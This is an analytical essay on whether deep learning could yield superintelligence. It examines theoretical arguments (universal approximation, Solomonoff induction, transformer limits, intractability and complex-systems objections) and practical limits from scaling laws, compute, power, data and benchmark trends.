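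Universal approximation also doesn't show that training would find the right parameters. Consider a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles data so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the result. A network could compute one exactly, since it is a long series of simple operations, but no known training method could learn it from examples. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (Erden, 2025) explains that, in practice, engineers use far more parameters than they need to represent a given function. The extra parameters help gradient descent get off plateaus, where it would otherwise stop making progress. Deep learning therefore depends on how large networks behave during training, which universal approximation doesn't cover.

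Landgrebe and Smith accept that the universal approximation theorem rules out representational capacity as the bottleneck. That seems right, and it means nobody can dismiss multi-layer networks the way Minsky and Papert dismissed the simplest perceptrons. But the theorem is no reason to prefer neural networks, because polynomials of high enough degree, which nobody expects to become superintelligent, can also approximate any continuous function on a bounded range. Mathematicians have known this since 1885.

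### What the brain proves

The human brain, a network of about 86 billion neurons that runs on roughly 20 watts, proves that some network of neurons is enough for human-level intelligence. Evolution is also unlikely to have reached the highest possible level of intelligence, given that nerve signals travel about a million times more slowly than signals in a computer.

The example of the brain supports deep learning only in the broadest sense, meaning any learning network of simple units. Biological neurons communicate in pulses, and nobody knows whether the brain's way of learning resembles gradient descent. A baby's brain also starts with wiring that took hundreds of millions of years to evolve, while a new artificial network starts with random numbers. Someone could therefore accept that neurons are enough and still doubt that artificial networks trained with backpropagation are.

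A more general argument from the brain applies to computers of every kind. The physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The brain is one, so such a computer could do whatever a brain does. Landgrebe and Smith object that Deutsch's principle is a conjecture, and that simulating a brain would require knowing the starting state of about $10^{26}$ interacting particles and the surroundings that affect them. They are surely right that nobody will build a superintelligence by simulating a brain particle by particle.

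Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, points out that even if human cognition depends on the chemistry of the brain, computation might produce the same abilities by different means. For example, a machine can do an accountant's sums without simulating the accountant's brain chemistry. This is a good reply to the objection that computers lack the brain's chemistry, but it defends symbolic AI just as well as deep learning.

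### Perfect prediction

Genewein and colleagues start with a mathematical description of perfect learning and argue that deep learning may approximate it. The description builds on a prediction method that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

Suppose a machine has seen the digits 01010101 and has to predict the next one. Solomonoff's method considers every computer program whose output begins with those digits. One such program prints "01" forever. Another prints these eight digits and then nothing but 1s. Each program $p$ gets a weight of $2^{-\ell(p)}$, where $\ell(p)$ is its length in bits, so a program that is 20 bits longer than another counts about a million times less. The probability of seeing some data $x$ is the total weight of the programs that produce it:

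$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,\to\,x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

The next digit is probably the one that the short programs agree on. Programs that predict wrongly drop out as more data arrive.

There is a simple proof that this works. If a program of length $\ell^*$ really is producing the data, that program is one of the terms in the sum. So $M(x)$ is at least $2^{-\ell^*}$, and

$$-\log_2 M(x) \le \ell^*$$

The left side is the method's total loss in bits. Developers reduce the same loss in pretraining, but they average it instead of adding it up. If the true rule fits into 1,000 bits, the method's total loss is at most 1,000 bits, even over a billion observations, so nearly all of its predictions must be almost perfect.

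AIXI, the ideal agent mentioned earlier, plans its actions with the same weighted mixture of programs. It explores without being instructed to, because learning about its surroundings leads to more reward later, and it stops exploring once there is little left to learn. No computer can run AIXI or Solomonoff's method exactly, because both depend on what every possible program would output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can determine, for every program, whether that program will ever finish.

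Pretraining resembles Solomonoff's method because prediction and compression are closely related. A good compression program uses short codes for likely text. It needs about one bit to store a token with a probability of one half, but 6.6 bits for a token with a probability of one in a hundred. Reducing a network's loss therefore amounts to finding a shorter description of the internet, which requires finding regularities in it. Genewein and colleagues treat pretraining as a limited approximation of ideal compression that improves with scale. They also cite theoretical work in which a strong enough predictor supplies most of what AIXI needs except planning, which developers could add through search and extra computation when the model answers.

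This resembles the current recipe rather well, but the argument depends on the network being expressive enough and the optimiser powerful enough. Universal approximation makes the first assumption plausible, but no comparable result supports the second. Genewein and colleagues don't regard the case as conclusive, and they leave open whether today's agents do anything like the planning that AIXI requires. They compare AIXI to thermodynamics, which describes engines in general but not how to build one.

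The comparison with AIXI has other gaps. AIXI keeps learning for as long as it runs, so its proper counterpart is a whole training procedure, not a finished model with frozen parameters. And in the original theory AIXI can't consider itself part of the world, because it only considers worlds that a computer could simulate, and no computer could simulate AIXI. A real superintelligence would have to think about its own hardware and about other systems like itself. (A recent extension of the theory addresses this.)

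The argument that deep learning approximates Solomonoff's method does not favour it over its rivals, because a symbolic system that searched directly for short programs would also approximate that method, arguably more faithfully. The argument is more useful against the complaint that predicting text is too modest a task to produce intelligence. Predicting text perfectly would require a great deal of intelligence, since the text includes proofs and records of experiments.

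### Millions of copies

Deep learning might only need to reach human level, if Genewein and colleagues are right that millions of fast copies of an AGI would together be superintelligent. They conservatively estimate that effective compute, which combines better chips, more spending and better algorithms, is growing about tenfold a year. After ten more years at that rate, there would be enough to run ten billion AI instances for every one running today.

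The amount of thinking is easily sufficient. If DeepMind's bar requires beating 30,000 experts who work for ten years, that is 300,000 person-years of work. A million copies of an AI running at ten times human speed would do ten million person-years in one year.

It is harder to know whether the copies would be much better together than alone. If 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote will be right only 60% of the time. Copies of one model would probably be closer to the second case, since they share their training and blind spots.

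Human organisations also gain from specialisation. Genewein and colleagues remark that Einstein could not have worked out general relativity if he had needed to grow his own food. They note that groups of AI agents today gain mainly from working in parallel, because the "specialists" are often the same general model with different instructions. But developers could train one copy for the equivalent of many human careers and then duplicate it perfectly. Copies can also share what they learn, including changes to their parameters, far faster than people can. These advantages make it plausible that a group of AI agents would be far more capable than its individual members, though nobody has shown this.

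The definition also requires speed. If experiments that can't be sped up take a fifth of a ten-year project, the project will last at least two years no matter how many copies work on it, but DeepMind's threshold allows about one year. This limit would apply to any superintelligence, however it was built. The argument from copies also applies to any AI, since engineers can duplicate any program. If that argument is right, deep learning only has to produce an AGI cheap enough to run in very large numbers.

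### What transformers cannot do in one pass

Some of the most precise arguments against current systems are theorems about transformers. They depend on details of the architecture, so they don't apply to computers in general.

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of sequential steps to compute the next token, however long the text is. Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that a single pass can therefore solve only problems that a fixed number of layers of simple voting circuits could solve, assuming the network's numerical precision grows only slowly with the length of the text. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal showed in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (2024) that replacing attention with Mamba layers doesn't remove the limit.

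Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups and reads out a long list of swaps. A person can follow the ball by updating its position after each swap. Most computer scientists believe, though nobody has proved, that no fixed number of voting layers could find the ball for lists of every length.

Peng, Narayanan and Papadimitriou, in *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024), found a limit on single layers that needs no unproven assumption. Imagine a text that lists everyone's mother, followed by the question of who Ana's mother's mother is. One layer can look up Ana's mother, but it can't use the answer to look up the next person, because all its lookups happen at the same time. It would have to carry a summary of the whole list instead. With $n$ people, and $H$ attention heads (parallel lookups) that each pass on $d$ numbers of $p$ bits, the layer is bound to make some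 mistakes once

$$n \log_2 n > H(d+1)p$$

A large model could realistically have 100 heads, 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, which makes the right side about 206,000. The family would need about 15,000 members for the left side to exceed that, and even then a second layer could do the second lookup.

The limit on cups is also milder in practice than it sounds, because a network can combine the swaps in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps take only ten rounds, so a network with a hundred layers would have more than enough. The limit is more serious for problems with no known shortcut like this, such as predicting what an arbitrary computer program will do after a million steps.

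Written reasoning lets a model spread a computation over many passes, because it reads each token it has written before producing the next. A model that writes down the ball's position after every swap needs to do only one easy step per pass. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal showed that the benefit depends on how many steps the model can write. If the number of steps grows with the logarithm of the input's length, the model gains very little. If it grows in proportion to the length, the model can do tasks like following the ball. If it can grow as any fixed power of the length, a slightly generalised transformer can solve every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time, which roughly means every problem with an efficient method. The extra steps take computation, and Peng and colleagues proved that a single-layer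 model needs many of them to follow long chains of lookups.

These results also answer a broader objection from *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks* (Bui, 2025), that neural networks are static function approximators and so can't become AGI at any scale. A laptop's processor is also a fixed circuit, but it can run any program because it works repeatedly on a memory that changes. Text that a model writes and then reads serves the same purpose, although it is a slow and awkward memory.

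Brains have a similar limit over short periods. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, so a judgement that takes half a second can involve only about a hundred steps in a row. People need more time, and often paper, for long multiplication. The theorems therefore show that an intelligent system needs time and somewhere to keep intermediate results, and reasoning models have both. The theorems leave open whether training will teach a model to choose the right steps.

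### The intractability theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues make a much more sweeping claim in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024). They say they have proved that creating human-like AI by machine learning is computationally intractable, and conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will almost certainly be nothing like a human mind.

The paper imagines an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, working under ideal conditions. She can use, for free, any learning method that anyone has invented or ever will. She can also collect as many perfect examples as she likes of how people behave in different situations. The paper grants that the mind is a kind of computation, so a program that behaves like a person does exist, and her task is to find one.

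The standard she has to meet looks very low. Suppose there are 1,000 possible behaviours and 10 of them would be human-like in a certain situation. Picking at random succeeds 1% of the time, and her program only has to do slightly better. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, gives the formal condition, which in simpler notation is

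$$q \ge \frac{h}{m} + \epsilon(n)$$

Here $q$ is the probability that her program picks a human-like behaviour, $h$ is the number of behaviours that are human-like in the situation, and $m$ is the number of all possible behaviours. The situation takes up to $n$ symbols to describe and comes from the same distribution, $\mathcal{D}$, as the examples. The margin $\epsilon(n)$ can shrink as $n$ grows, but no faster than some fixed power of $1/n$. The program also has to be shorter than a given length, and the method has to find it with non-negligible probability.

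The proof relies on a different problem that computer scientists already know to be intractable. In that problem, each example pairs a string of bits with a one-bit answer. Either some short program predicts the answers perfectly, or no short program does appreciably better than guessing, and the task is to tell which. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient method that always worked, she could give it these examples, treating the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours. If the method produced a program that beat guessing, a perfect program must exist, and if it failed, none does. Her method would therefore solve the intractable problem efficiently, so it can't exist.

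Guerzhoy objects that $\mathcal{D}$ starts out as the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer could efficiently sample from. A method could work well on human behaviour and still fail on the strange distributions that make the other problem hard. On this reading, the theorem shows only that no method can efficiently learn everything, which researchers have known since the 1980s.

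He supports this by showing that the same proof would rule out tasks machines can already do. Replacing "human behaviour" with "the labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs, leaves the mathematics unchanged. The proof would then show that no machine can learn to label those photographs, which deep networks have done well since 2012. It would even apply to deciding whether a picture's average brightness is above 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

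Human behaviour is structured, so a learner can ignore most of the possibilities. For example, a chess player's moves nearly always obey the rules of chess. Learning methods also have built-in biases towards some patterns, and a method whose biases suit the task can succeed where a blind search would take too long. A proof that human behaviour can't be learned in practice would have to show that no practical method has biases that suit it.

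One possible defence of the theorem is that people can carry out almost any algorithm, so their behaviour includes the hard cases. Guerzhoy replies that people have little working memory and need to write down their intermediate steps. The learning problem may become much easier if the examples include those steps. Without them, it can become impossible simply because the examples lack necessary information, just as nobody could learn to predict messages written with a secret code book without seeing the book.

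This rebuttal seems decisive against the theorem as a claim about AGI. But Guerzhoy adds that he hasn't proved the opposite, and human behaviour might still be too hard to learn.

Even if the theorem were sound, it would count against every way of learning from examples, not just deep learning. Its implications for brains are less obvious. *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* describes a common assumption in cognitive science, which it traces partly to van Rooij, that whatever the mind does must be possible in a realistic amount of time. The theorem is compatible with this, because running an efficient program is different from finding one, and evolution never had to match a set of examples of human behaviour.

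Children come closer to Dr. Ingenia's position. They observe other people and soon predict their behaviour far better than chance. If children can do this because evolution gave them useful preferences about what to learn, some preferences make human behaviour learnable. Engineers would have to find preferences that work as well, or get them indirectly from data.

### Minds as complex systems

Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith have argued since their 2022 book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that AGI is mathematically impossible. They say that a computer can only run mathematical models, and that no one can make an adequate model of a human mind because the mind belongs to a living organism, which is a "complex system". Such a system exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts change one another as they interact, and it has no fixed set of possible states.

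Their 2026 restatement bases much of this on ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a very long time gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once:

$$\lim_{T \to \infty}\frac{1}{T}\int_0^T X(t)\,dt = E[X]$$

Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example of the opposite from economics. A gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 in each round, with equal probability. Average wealth across all possible gamblers grows by 5% a round, so a $100 stake becomes about $13,000 on average after a hundred rounds. But a typical gambler has as many bad rounds as good ones, and one good round and one bad round together multiply wealth by 0.9. After a hundred rounds, that gambler has about 52 cents. A few very lucky gamblers account for the high average.

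Guarantees about a machine learning model's performance usually hold only if the training examples and the situations where it is used come from the same distribution, so a model that does well on every test can still fail when the world changes. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and societies keep changing in ways that make it impossible to meet this condition, so past data is never an adequate sample of the future.

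Landgrebe and Smith have identified a real weakness, but the lack of a guarantee that a model will succeed doesn't mean it must fail. In the gambling example, a model can predict the typical gambler's decline by using the average of the logarithm of wealth instead of the average of wealth itself. They warn that this simple case doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which may be true. But they would still need to show that no learnable regularity is good enough for intelligent behaviour, which is a much stronger claim than that no model captures everything.

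Rapaport, replying to a draft of the 2022 book, questions whether anyone needs to model the complex system. Even if such a system produces human intelligence, another kind of intelligence with similar abilities might be easier to compute. He also notes that a textbook on complex systems that Landgrebe and Smith cite describes such systems as algorithmic.

The brain is the hardest case for their argument. They are strict materialists, and they say that the brain can respond well to these unpredictable processes without any preparation. So at least one finite physical system copes with a changing world, although evolution and experience could only prepare it using the past. They answer that nobody can obtain a mathematical model of how it does so. But nobody writes down such a model in deep learning either. Training adjusts a network until it behaves well, and engineers often can't explain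 the result. Their argument therefore doesn't rule out a trained network that copes as the brain does, unless they can identify something that evolution could build into brains but training could never build into networks.

The restatement also criticises the evidence from benchmarks. It cites an OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model had often failed, which found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some tests rejected correct solutions, which would make models look worse than they are. Models could also reproduce some of the reference solutions. This suggests that their training data included those solutions, which would make them look better than they are. Landgrebe and Smith concede that none of this proves AGI impossible.

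They do make one testable prediction, that machines will fail on sequences of tokens absent from their training data. The mathematical results of 2026 count against the simplest version of this prediction, because a new proof can't simply be copied from the training data. Besides the hundreds of manuscripts already mentioned, Genewein and colleagues list an AI-built proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe flowing fluids. However, mathematics is unusually stable, so these successes are weaker evidence of how a model would handle an unfamiliar political crisis.

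If their main argument were right, it would rule out symbolic AI and every other program along with deep learning. Someone who wants to replace deep learning with a better kind of software can't consistently rely on the argument.

### Gödel's theorem and the Chinese Room

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that a person can see that such a statement is true while a machine that follows the rules can't prove it, so minds aren't machines. But a person can't be sure the statement is true without first establishing that the rules are consistent, which people may be unable to do for complicated rules. People also have limits of this kind. Lucas couldn't consistently assert the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence", though everyone else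 can see that it is true.

*One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), an overview of the theory behind AIXI, calls it a fallacy to assume that minds or machines are infallible at deduction. Language models guess, make mistakes and sometimes correct themselves, so Gödel's theorem doesn't limit their guesses in the way it limits the theorems of a consistent formal system. Lucas's argument would also apply to brains if a computer could simulate their physics. The physicist Roger Penrose, who defends a similar argument, avoids this by proposing that the brain may depend on physics that no computer can simulate, but there is little evidence for this proposal.

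John Searle's Chinese Room argument, from 1980, holds that running a program can never be enough for understanding. Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following a rulebook for answering Chinese messages. His answers convince the people outside that he knows Chinese, but he doesn't understand a word. A standard reply is that the whole room might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, just as a brain can understand English even though no single neuron does.

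The Chinese Room argument matters much more for whether an AI has a mind than for whether it is superintelligent, because Searle assumes from the start that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If the room could also produce better science than an entire research field, it would meet DeepMind's standard for superintelligence whether or not anything inside it understood the work.

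## Whether the compute, data and money could be enough

Even if some deep network would be superintelligent, training it might take more chips and electricity than anyone could obtain. Researchers have measured how a network's error falls with more training, and they can forecast the supply of chips and power a few years ahead. They know far less about how much of each it would take to train a superintelligence.

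### What it costs to halve the error

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters. The loss fell smoothly as the models, the data and the compute grew, in some cases over more than seven orders of magnitude. When they spent compute $C$ in the best way, the loss followed

$$L(C) = \left(\frac{C_c}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

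where $C_c$ is a constant. With an exponent of 0.05, as in the earlier example, halving the loss takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times the compute. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, told the podcast 80,000 Hours that he would have thought of this as a "pretty bad scaling relationship". If accuracy means one divided by the loss, he points out in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, then accuracy grows only as the twentieth root of compute.

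A million-fold increase is more plausible than it sounds, because compute has been growing exponentially. At four times a year, it would take about ten years, since $4^{10} \approx 10^6$. At ten times a year, which is how fast Genewein and colleagues estimate effective compute is growing, it would take six years.

Kaplan and colleagues also concluded that developers should spend most of any extra compute on bigger models. For 100 times the compute, their results implied a model about 29 times as large and only 3.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), trained over 400 models and found that model size and the amount of text should each grow tenfold. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, which was four times as large and had used about as much compute.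 Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, found that most of the disagreement arose because the 2020 study used small models and, when counting their parameters, left out those that turn tokens into lists of numbers.

The 2020 formula also has no floor, although Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. Nobody can predict the next name in a list of strangers, however clever they are. Hoffmann and colleagues therefore added an irreducible error $E$:

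$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants to fit. Their fit turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from the colours of the dots in a published graph and found that the curve missed them. The reported margins of error were so narrow that they would have required over 600,000 training runs, when the team had probably done fewer than 500. A poor setting had made the fitting program stop too early, as one of the original team's lead authors confirmed. The corrected formula is

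$$L(N,D) = 1.82 + \frac{482}{N^{0.348}} + \frac{2085}{D^{0.366}}$$

For Chinchilla this gives a loss of about 1.97, of which 1.82 is the floor. Unlimited parameters and text would lower the loss by about 8%, and no amount of compute would halve it. (OpenAI's reported losses below 1 don't contradict this, because the number depends on which text a laboratory uses and how its software cuts the text into tokens.)

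Reducing the part of the error above the floor takes much less compute than the 2020 formula suggests. Pearce and Song estimate its exponent at 0.178, so halving it takes $2^{1/0.178}$, or about 49, times the compute. If compute grows fourfold a year, it would increase that much in less than three years. The compute needed to halve the error therefore depends on whether the error includes the floor.

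These numbers are sensitive to the floor. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) finds that, for six models from one series, leaving out the floor changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two. The correction to the Chinchilla formula raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82, which cut the estimated room for improving Chinchilla by about a third. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model whose slope can differ from one range to another. A formula that fits models of up to 16 billion parameters may be badly wrong for a model a million times larger.

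### Why a lower error doesn't date superintelligence

A large gain in ability could barely change a model's loss, because the loss is an average over all tokens and most tokens are ordinary. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the decisive step in a scientific argument. A model that raises the probability it assigns to that token from 1% to 50% lowers its loss on the token by 3.9, but lowers its average loss by only 0.0004, which is too small to see on a graph.

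Small improvements in per-step accuracy can also have sudden effects on long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake 37% of the time. Halving its error rate raises this to 61%, and dividing the error rate by ten raises it to 90%. Genewein and colleagues mention recent analyses suggesting that at least some apparent jumps in ability come from how researchers score results, which would fit this pattern.

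Ord is right that each further reduction in loss is expensive, but further gains in ability need not be. The progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2 showed that models can become far more capable while the loss hardly changes. This loose relationship between loss and ability also undermines optimistic forecasts. Nobody knows which loss, if any, would correspond to superintelligence, so neither the six years nor the ten is an estimate of when it will arrive.

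### How fast effective compute is growing

Genewein and colleagues multiply three trends to get their figure of ten times a year. Chips provide about 1.5 times as much computation per dollar each year, companies spend about 2.5 times as much on them, and better algorithms divide the computation needed for a given result by about three:

$$1.5 \times 2.5 \times 3 = 11.25$$

They round this down to 10. Researchers measure the algorithmic part by how much computation it takes to match an old result, such as the 2012 photograph-recognition score of AlexNet, an early deep network. Most of the improvement has come from many small changes. A more recent estimate of the algorithmic part, which covers many benchmarks, is six times a year instead of three.

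Each factor is uncertain, and the errors multiply. Spending could also stop growing. But *Trends in AI*, a statistics page that the research organisation Epoch AI updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. That is faster than the 3.75-fold growth you get from multiplying DeepMind's figures for chips and spending.

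| Assumption | Growth per year | Growth in six years | Years to grow a million-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending stops growing; chips and algorithms keep improving | 4.5 times | 8,000 times | 9 |
| Estimate by Genewein and colleagues | 10 times | 1 million times | 6 |
| Epoch's training trend, with algorithms at 3 times a year | 15 times | 11 million times | 5 |
| Epoch's training trend, with algorithms at 6 times a year | 30 times | 730 million times | 4 |

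The six-year forecasts differ by a factor of almost 90,000, although every assumption in the table is defensible.

Another problem with counting algorithms this way is that reaching an old result with less compute doesn't show that we can reach a new one. A trick that cuts the compute needed to train small models to a third might help the largest models less. Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents of today's language models come from general features of the transformer, and that changing the data or the details of the architecture affects only the multiplying constants. If so, ordinary progress reduces the compute needed for training without making the curve steeper. A different kind of system might have a better exponent. If the exponent doubled from 0.178, for instance, halving the removable error would take seven times the compute instead of 49. Their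 article is a position paper, so it's too early to treat the exponents as settled, but it gives a concrete reason why a new paradigm could be worth more than many small improvements to the old one.

### Money, power and text

The cost of training leading models is growing by a factor of 3.5 a year, according to Epoch AI. At that rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $500 million to about $260 billion in five years.

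Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) explains why leading laboratories can keep growing for a while, but not for long. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world GDP. OpenAI and Anthropic probably had only 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, so they can grow by taking a larger share. If they started with 20% and quadrupled their compute every year while the world total tripled, they would be using about 80% of the total within five years.

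After that, they could keep quadrupling each year only if the whole industry's compute did too. Even with chips improving by about 50% a year, spending would have to grow 2.7-fold a year. If it started at $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach about $19 trillion in 2030, or around a sixth of current world output. The newsletter concludes that this growth would be feasible only if AI began to accelerate the economy dramatically. It doesn't predict that compute would suddenly stop growing, because even level spending would keep adding chips, and the chips would keep improving.

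AI companies may run short of electricity before they run short of money. PYMNTS's *AI Supercomputers May Run Into Power Constraints by 2030* describes an April 2025 paper in which Epoch projected that the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 would need 2 million chips, $200 billion and nine gigawatts of power, enough for roughly nine million American homes. Epoch thought companies would probably find the chips and the capital, but might not find the power. Epoch AI's *Power demands of frontier AI training* estimates that training, experiments and answering users each take roughly a third of the power that AI uses, so a company could train a larger model by serving fewer customers.

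The largest known AI data centre in November 2026 was SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, with the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s (an Nvidia chip). An H100 does at most about $10^{15}$ operations a second. If the whole site ran at 40% of its peak for 100 days, it would do about $5 \times 10^{27}$ operations. That is ten times as many as in the largest training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, which trained Grok 4. Meta's Hyperion site should have about 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028. But training compute would grow more than sixfold over the same period if it stayed on trend, so developers would have to join several sites or train for longer.

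Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* examined power, chip manufacturing, data and a "latency wall" as possible limits on scaling. The latency wall arises because each training step has to wait for signals to pass through the whole network and between the chips. Adding chips lets a laboratory process more text in each step, but can't make the steps arbitrarily short. According to The Decoder, the study concluded that a training run of $2 \times 10^{29}$ operations would be technically feasible by 2030, with power and chip production as the biggest obstacles. Such a run would use about 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, and 400 times as much as Grok 4.

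Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* likewise finds that compute, investment, data and energy could all stay on trend until 2030. It names changes in investors' mood, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy among the most credible reasons growth might depart from the trend. This finding is compatible with the newsletter's warning, since growth that is feasible until 2030 can still be impossible to sustain for another ten years.

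Text could run out even sooner. Longterm Wiki cites Epoch's estimate of about 300 trillion tokens of high-quality text and says developers will exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032. It is about 15 times the 20 trillion tokens NVIDIA used to train Nemotron 3 Ultra. If data and parameters grow in step, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommend, 15 times the text supports $15^2 = 225$ times the compute. Training compute that grows fivefold a year would reach that limit in less than three and a half years.

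But developers have more ways around a shortage of text than a shortage of power. A model can learn from answers that it has used extra computation to improve, as AlphaZero did, although Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that training a model repeatedly on its own unfiltered output can make it worse. Simulators and reinforcement learning also produce new data, and people learn language from far less text, which suggests that better methods could help models learn more from the text that already exists. Genewein and colleagues think that, with these measures, the "data wall" may slow progress but not stop it. The measures work best where a program can check the answers, so history or politics may benefit much less than mathematics.

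Electrical power is therefore the limit companies are most likely to hit first, followed closely by chip production. If they overcome both, money becomes the main constraint in the early 2030s.

### The cost of reinforcement learning

Pretraining's scaling laws don't cover reinforcement learning, which now takes a large share of the compute. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) for the first large systematic study of how reinforcement learning scales, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They fitted S-shaped curves, in which performance rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off. If this is the right shape, adding compute to the same training recipe eventually barely improves performance, and further progress requires a better recipe.

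In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord uses OpenAI's published results to compare two ways of improving a reasoning model: letting it think for longer when it answers, and giving it more reinforcement learning beforehand. He finds that matching the gain from 100 times as much thinking typically takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning still improved models quickly at first because developers had been spending almost nothing on it. Suppose pretraining costs 1,000 units and reinforcement learning costs one. Increasing the reinforcement learning 1,000-fold only doubles the total bill. The next tenfold increase raises the bill from 2,000 units to 11,000, and each one after that multiplies it by almost ten. Ord expects such increases to become impractical soon, leaving developers to rely on having models think longer about each question. Users would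 then have to pay for the extra computation with every question, whereas a developer pays for training only once.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that longer thinking is often the cheaper choice for tasks a model can already do if it thinks long enough. But reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they couldn't do before, however long they thought. The reply adds that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales, and that it has probably become more efficient since the early reasoning models Ord studied.

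The cost of thinking also falls over time. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips and algorithms alone make a fixed AI workload at least four times cheaper each year. At that rate, a task that needs $1 billion of computation today would cost about $250,000 in six years. Ord's argument therefore gives more reason to expect that the newest abilities will be expensive than that they will stay expensive. That difference could matter a great deal for a superintelligence made of millions of copies, because almost all of the cost would come from running them.

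### What scale and better algorithms have bought

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into a single scale, so models that took different tests can be compared. Epoch AI scores GPT-4, released in March 2023, at about 126 and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, at 167. It reports that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Much of the recent progress therefore came from using the same kind of network in a new way, not just from making it larger.

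The index has risen in a straight line while the resources behind it have grown exponentially. If it gains 14 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute, progress would slow but continue after spending stopped growing. Effective compute would still grow 4.5-fold a year, which would add about 9 points a year to the index. This calculation assumes that the straight line continues, and nobody knows what a superintelligence would score.

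METR measures a model's ability by its "50% time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. By May, METR had estimated a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The January figures imply that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute later found a doubling time of about four months for a stricter version of the measure.

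METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. A score near this limit may mean only that the tests have become too easy, and METR described its June results for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. So we can't use the chart to tell whether progress sped up or slowed down in the second half of 2026.

A long horizon also doesn't imply high reliability. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord summarises a simple model in which an AI agent has a constant chance of failing during each minute that the task would take a person. An agent with horizon $h$ then completes a task of length $t$ with probability

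$$P = 2^{-t/h}$$

If an AI system's failure rate is constant throughout a task, a system that succeeds half the time on 16-hour tasks would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours, but 99% of the time only on tasks of 14 minutes or less. DeepMind's bar for superintelligence requires reliable success on vastly longer problems. But the same assumption makes improvement look easier, since halving the failure rate doubles the length of task the system can complete at every level of reliability.

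Ten years of full-time work is about 20,000 hours, a little over ten doublings from 16 hours. At four months per doubling, the horizon would reach it in about three and a half years. But METR's tasks are mostly about software, and their answers are fairly easy to score. Nobody has a collection of ten-year research projects to test the forecast on, and even a decade of one person's work is a small part of what it would take to meet DeepMind's bar.

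### How much would be enough

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI) in *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*. Transformative AI means roughly AI with an impact as large as the Industrial Revolution's, so her target was not superintelligence. She compared training with several biological processes that had produced intelligence. If the brain does about $10^{15}$ operations a second, it does about $10^{24}$ in its first thirty years. She estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of evolution did about $10^{41}$.

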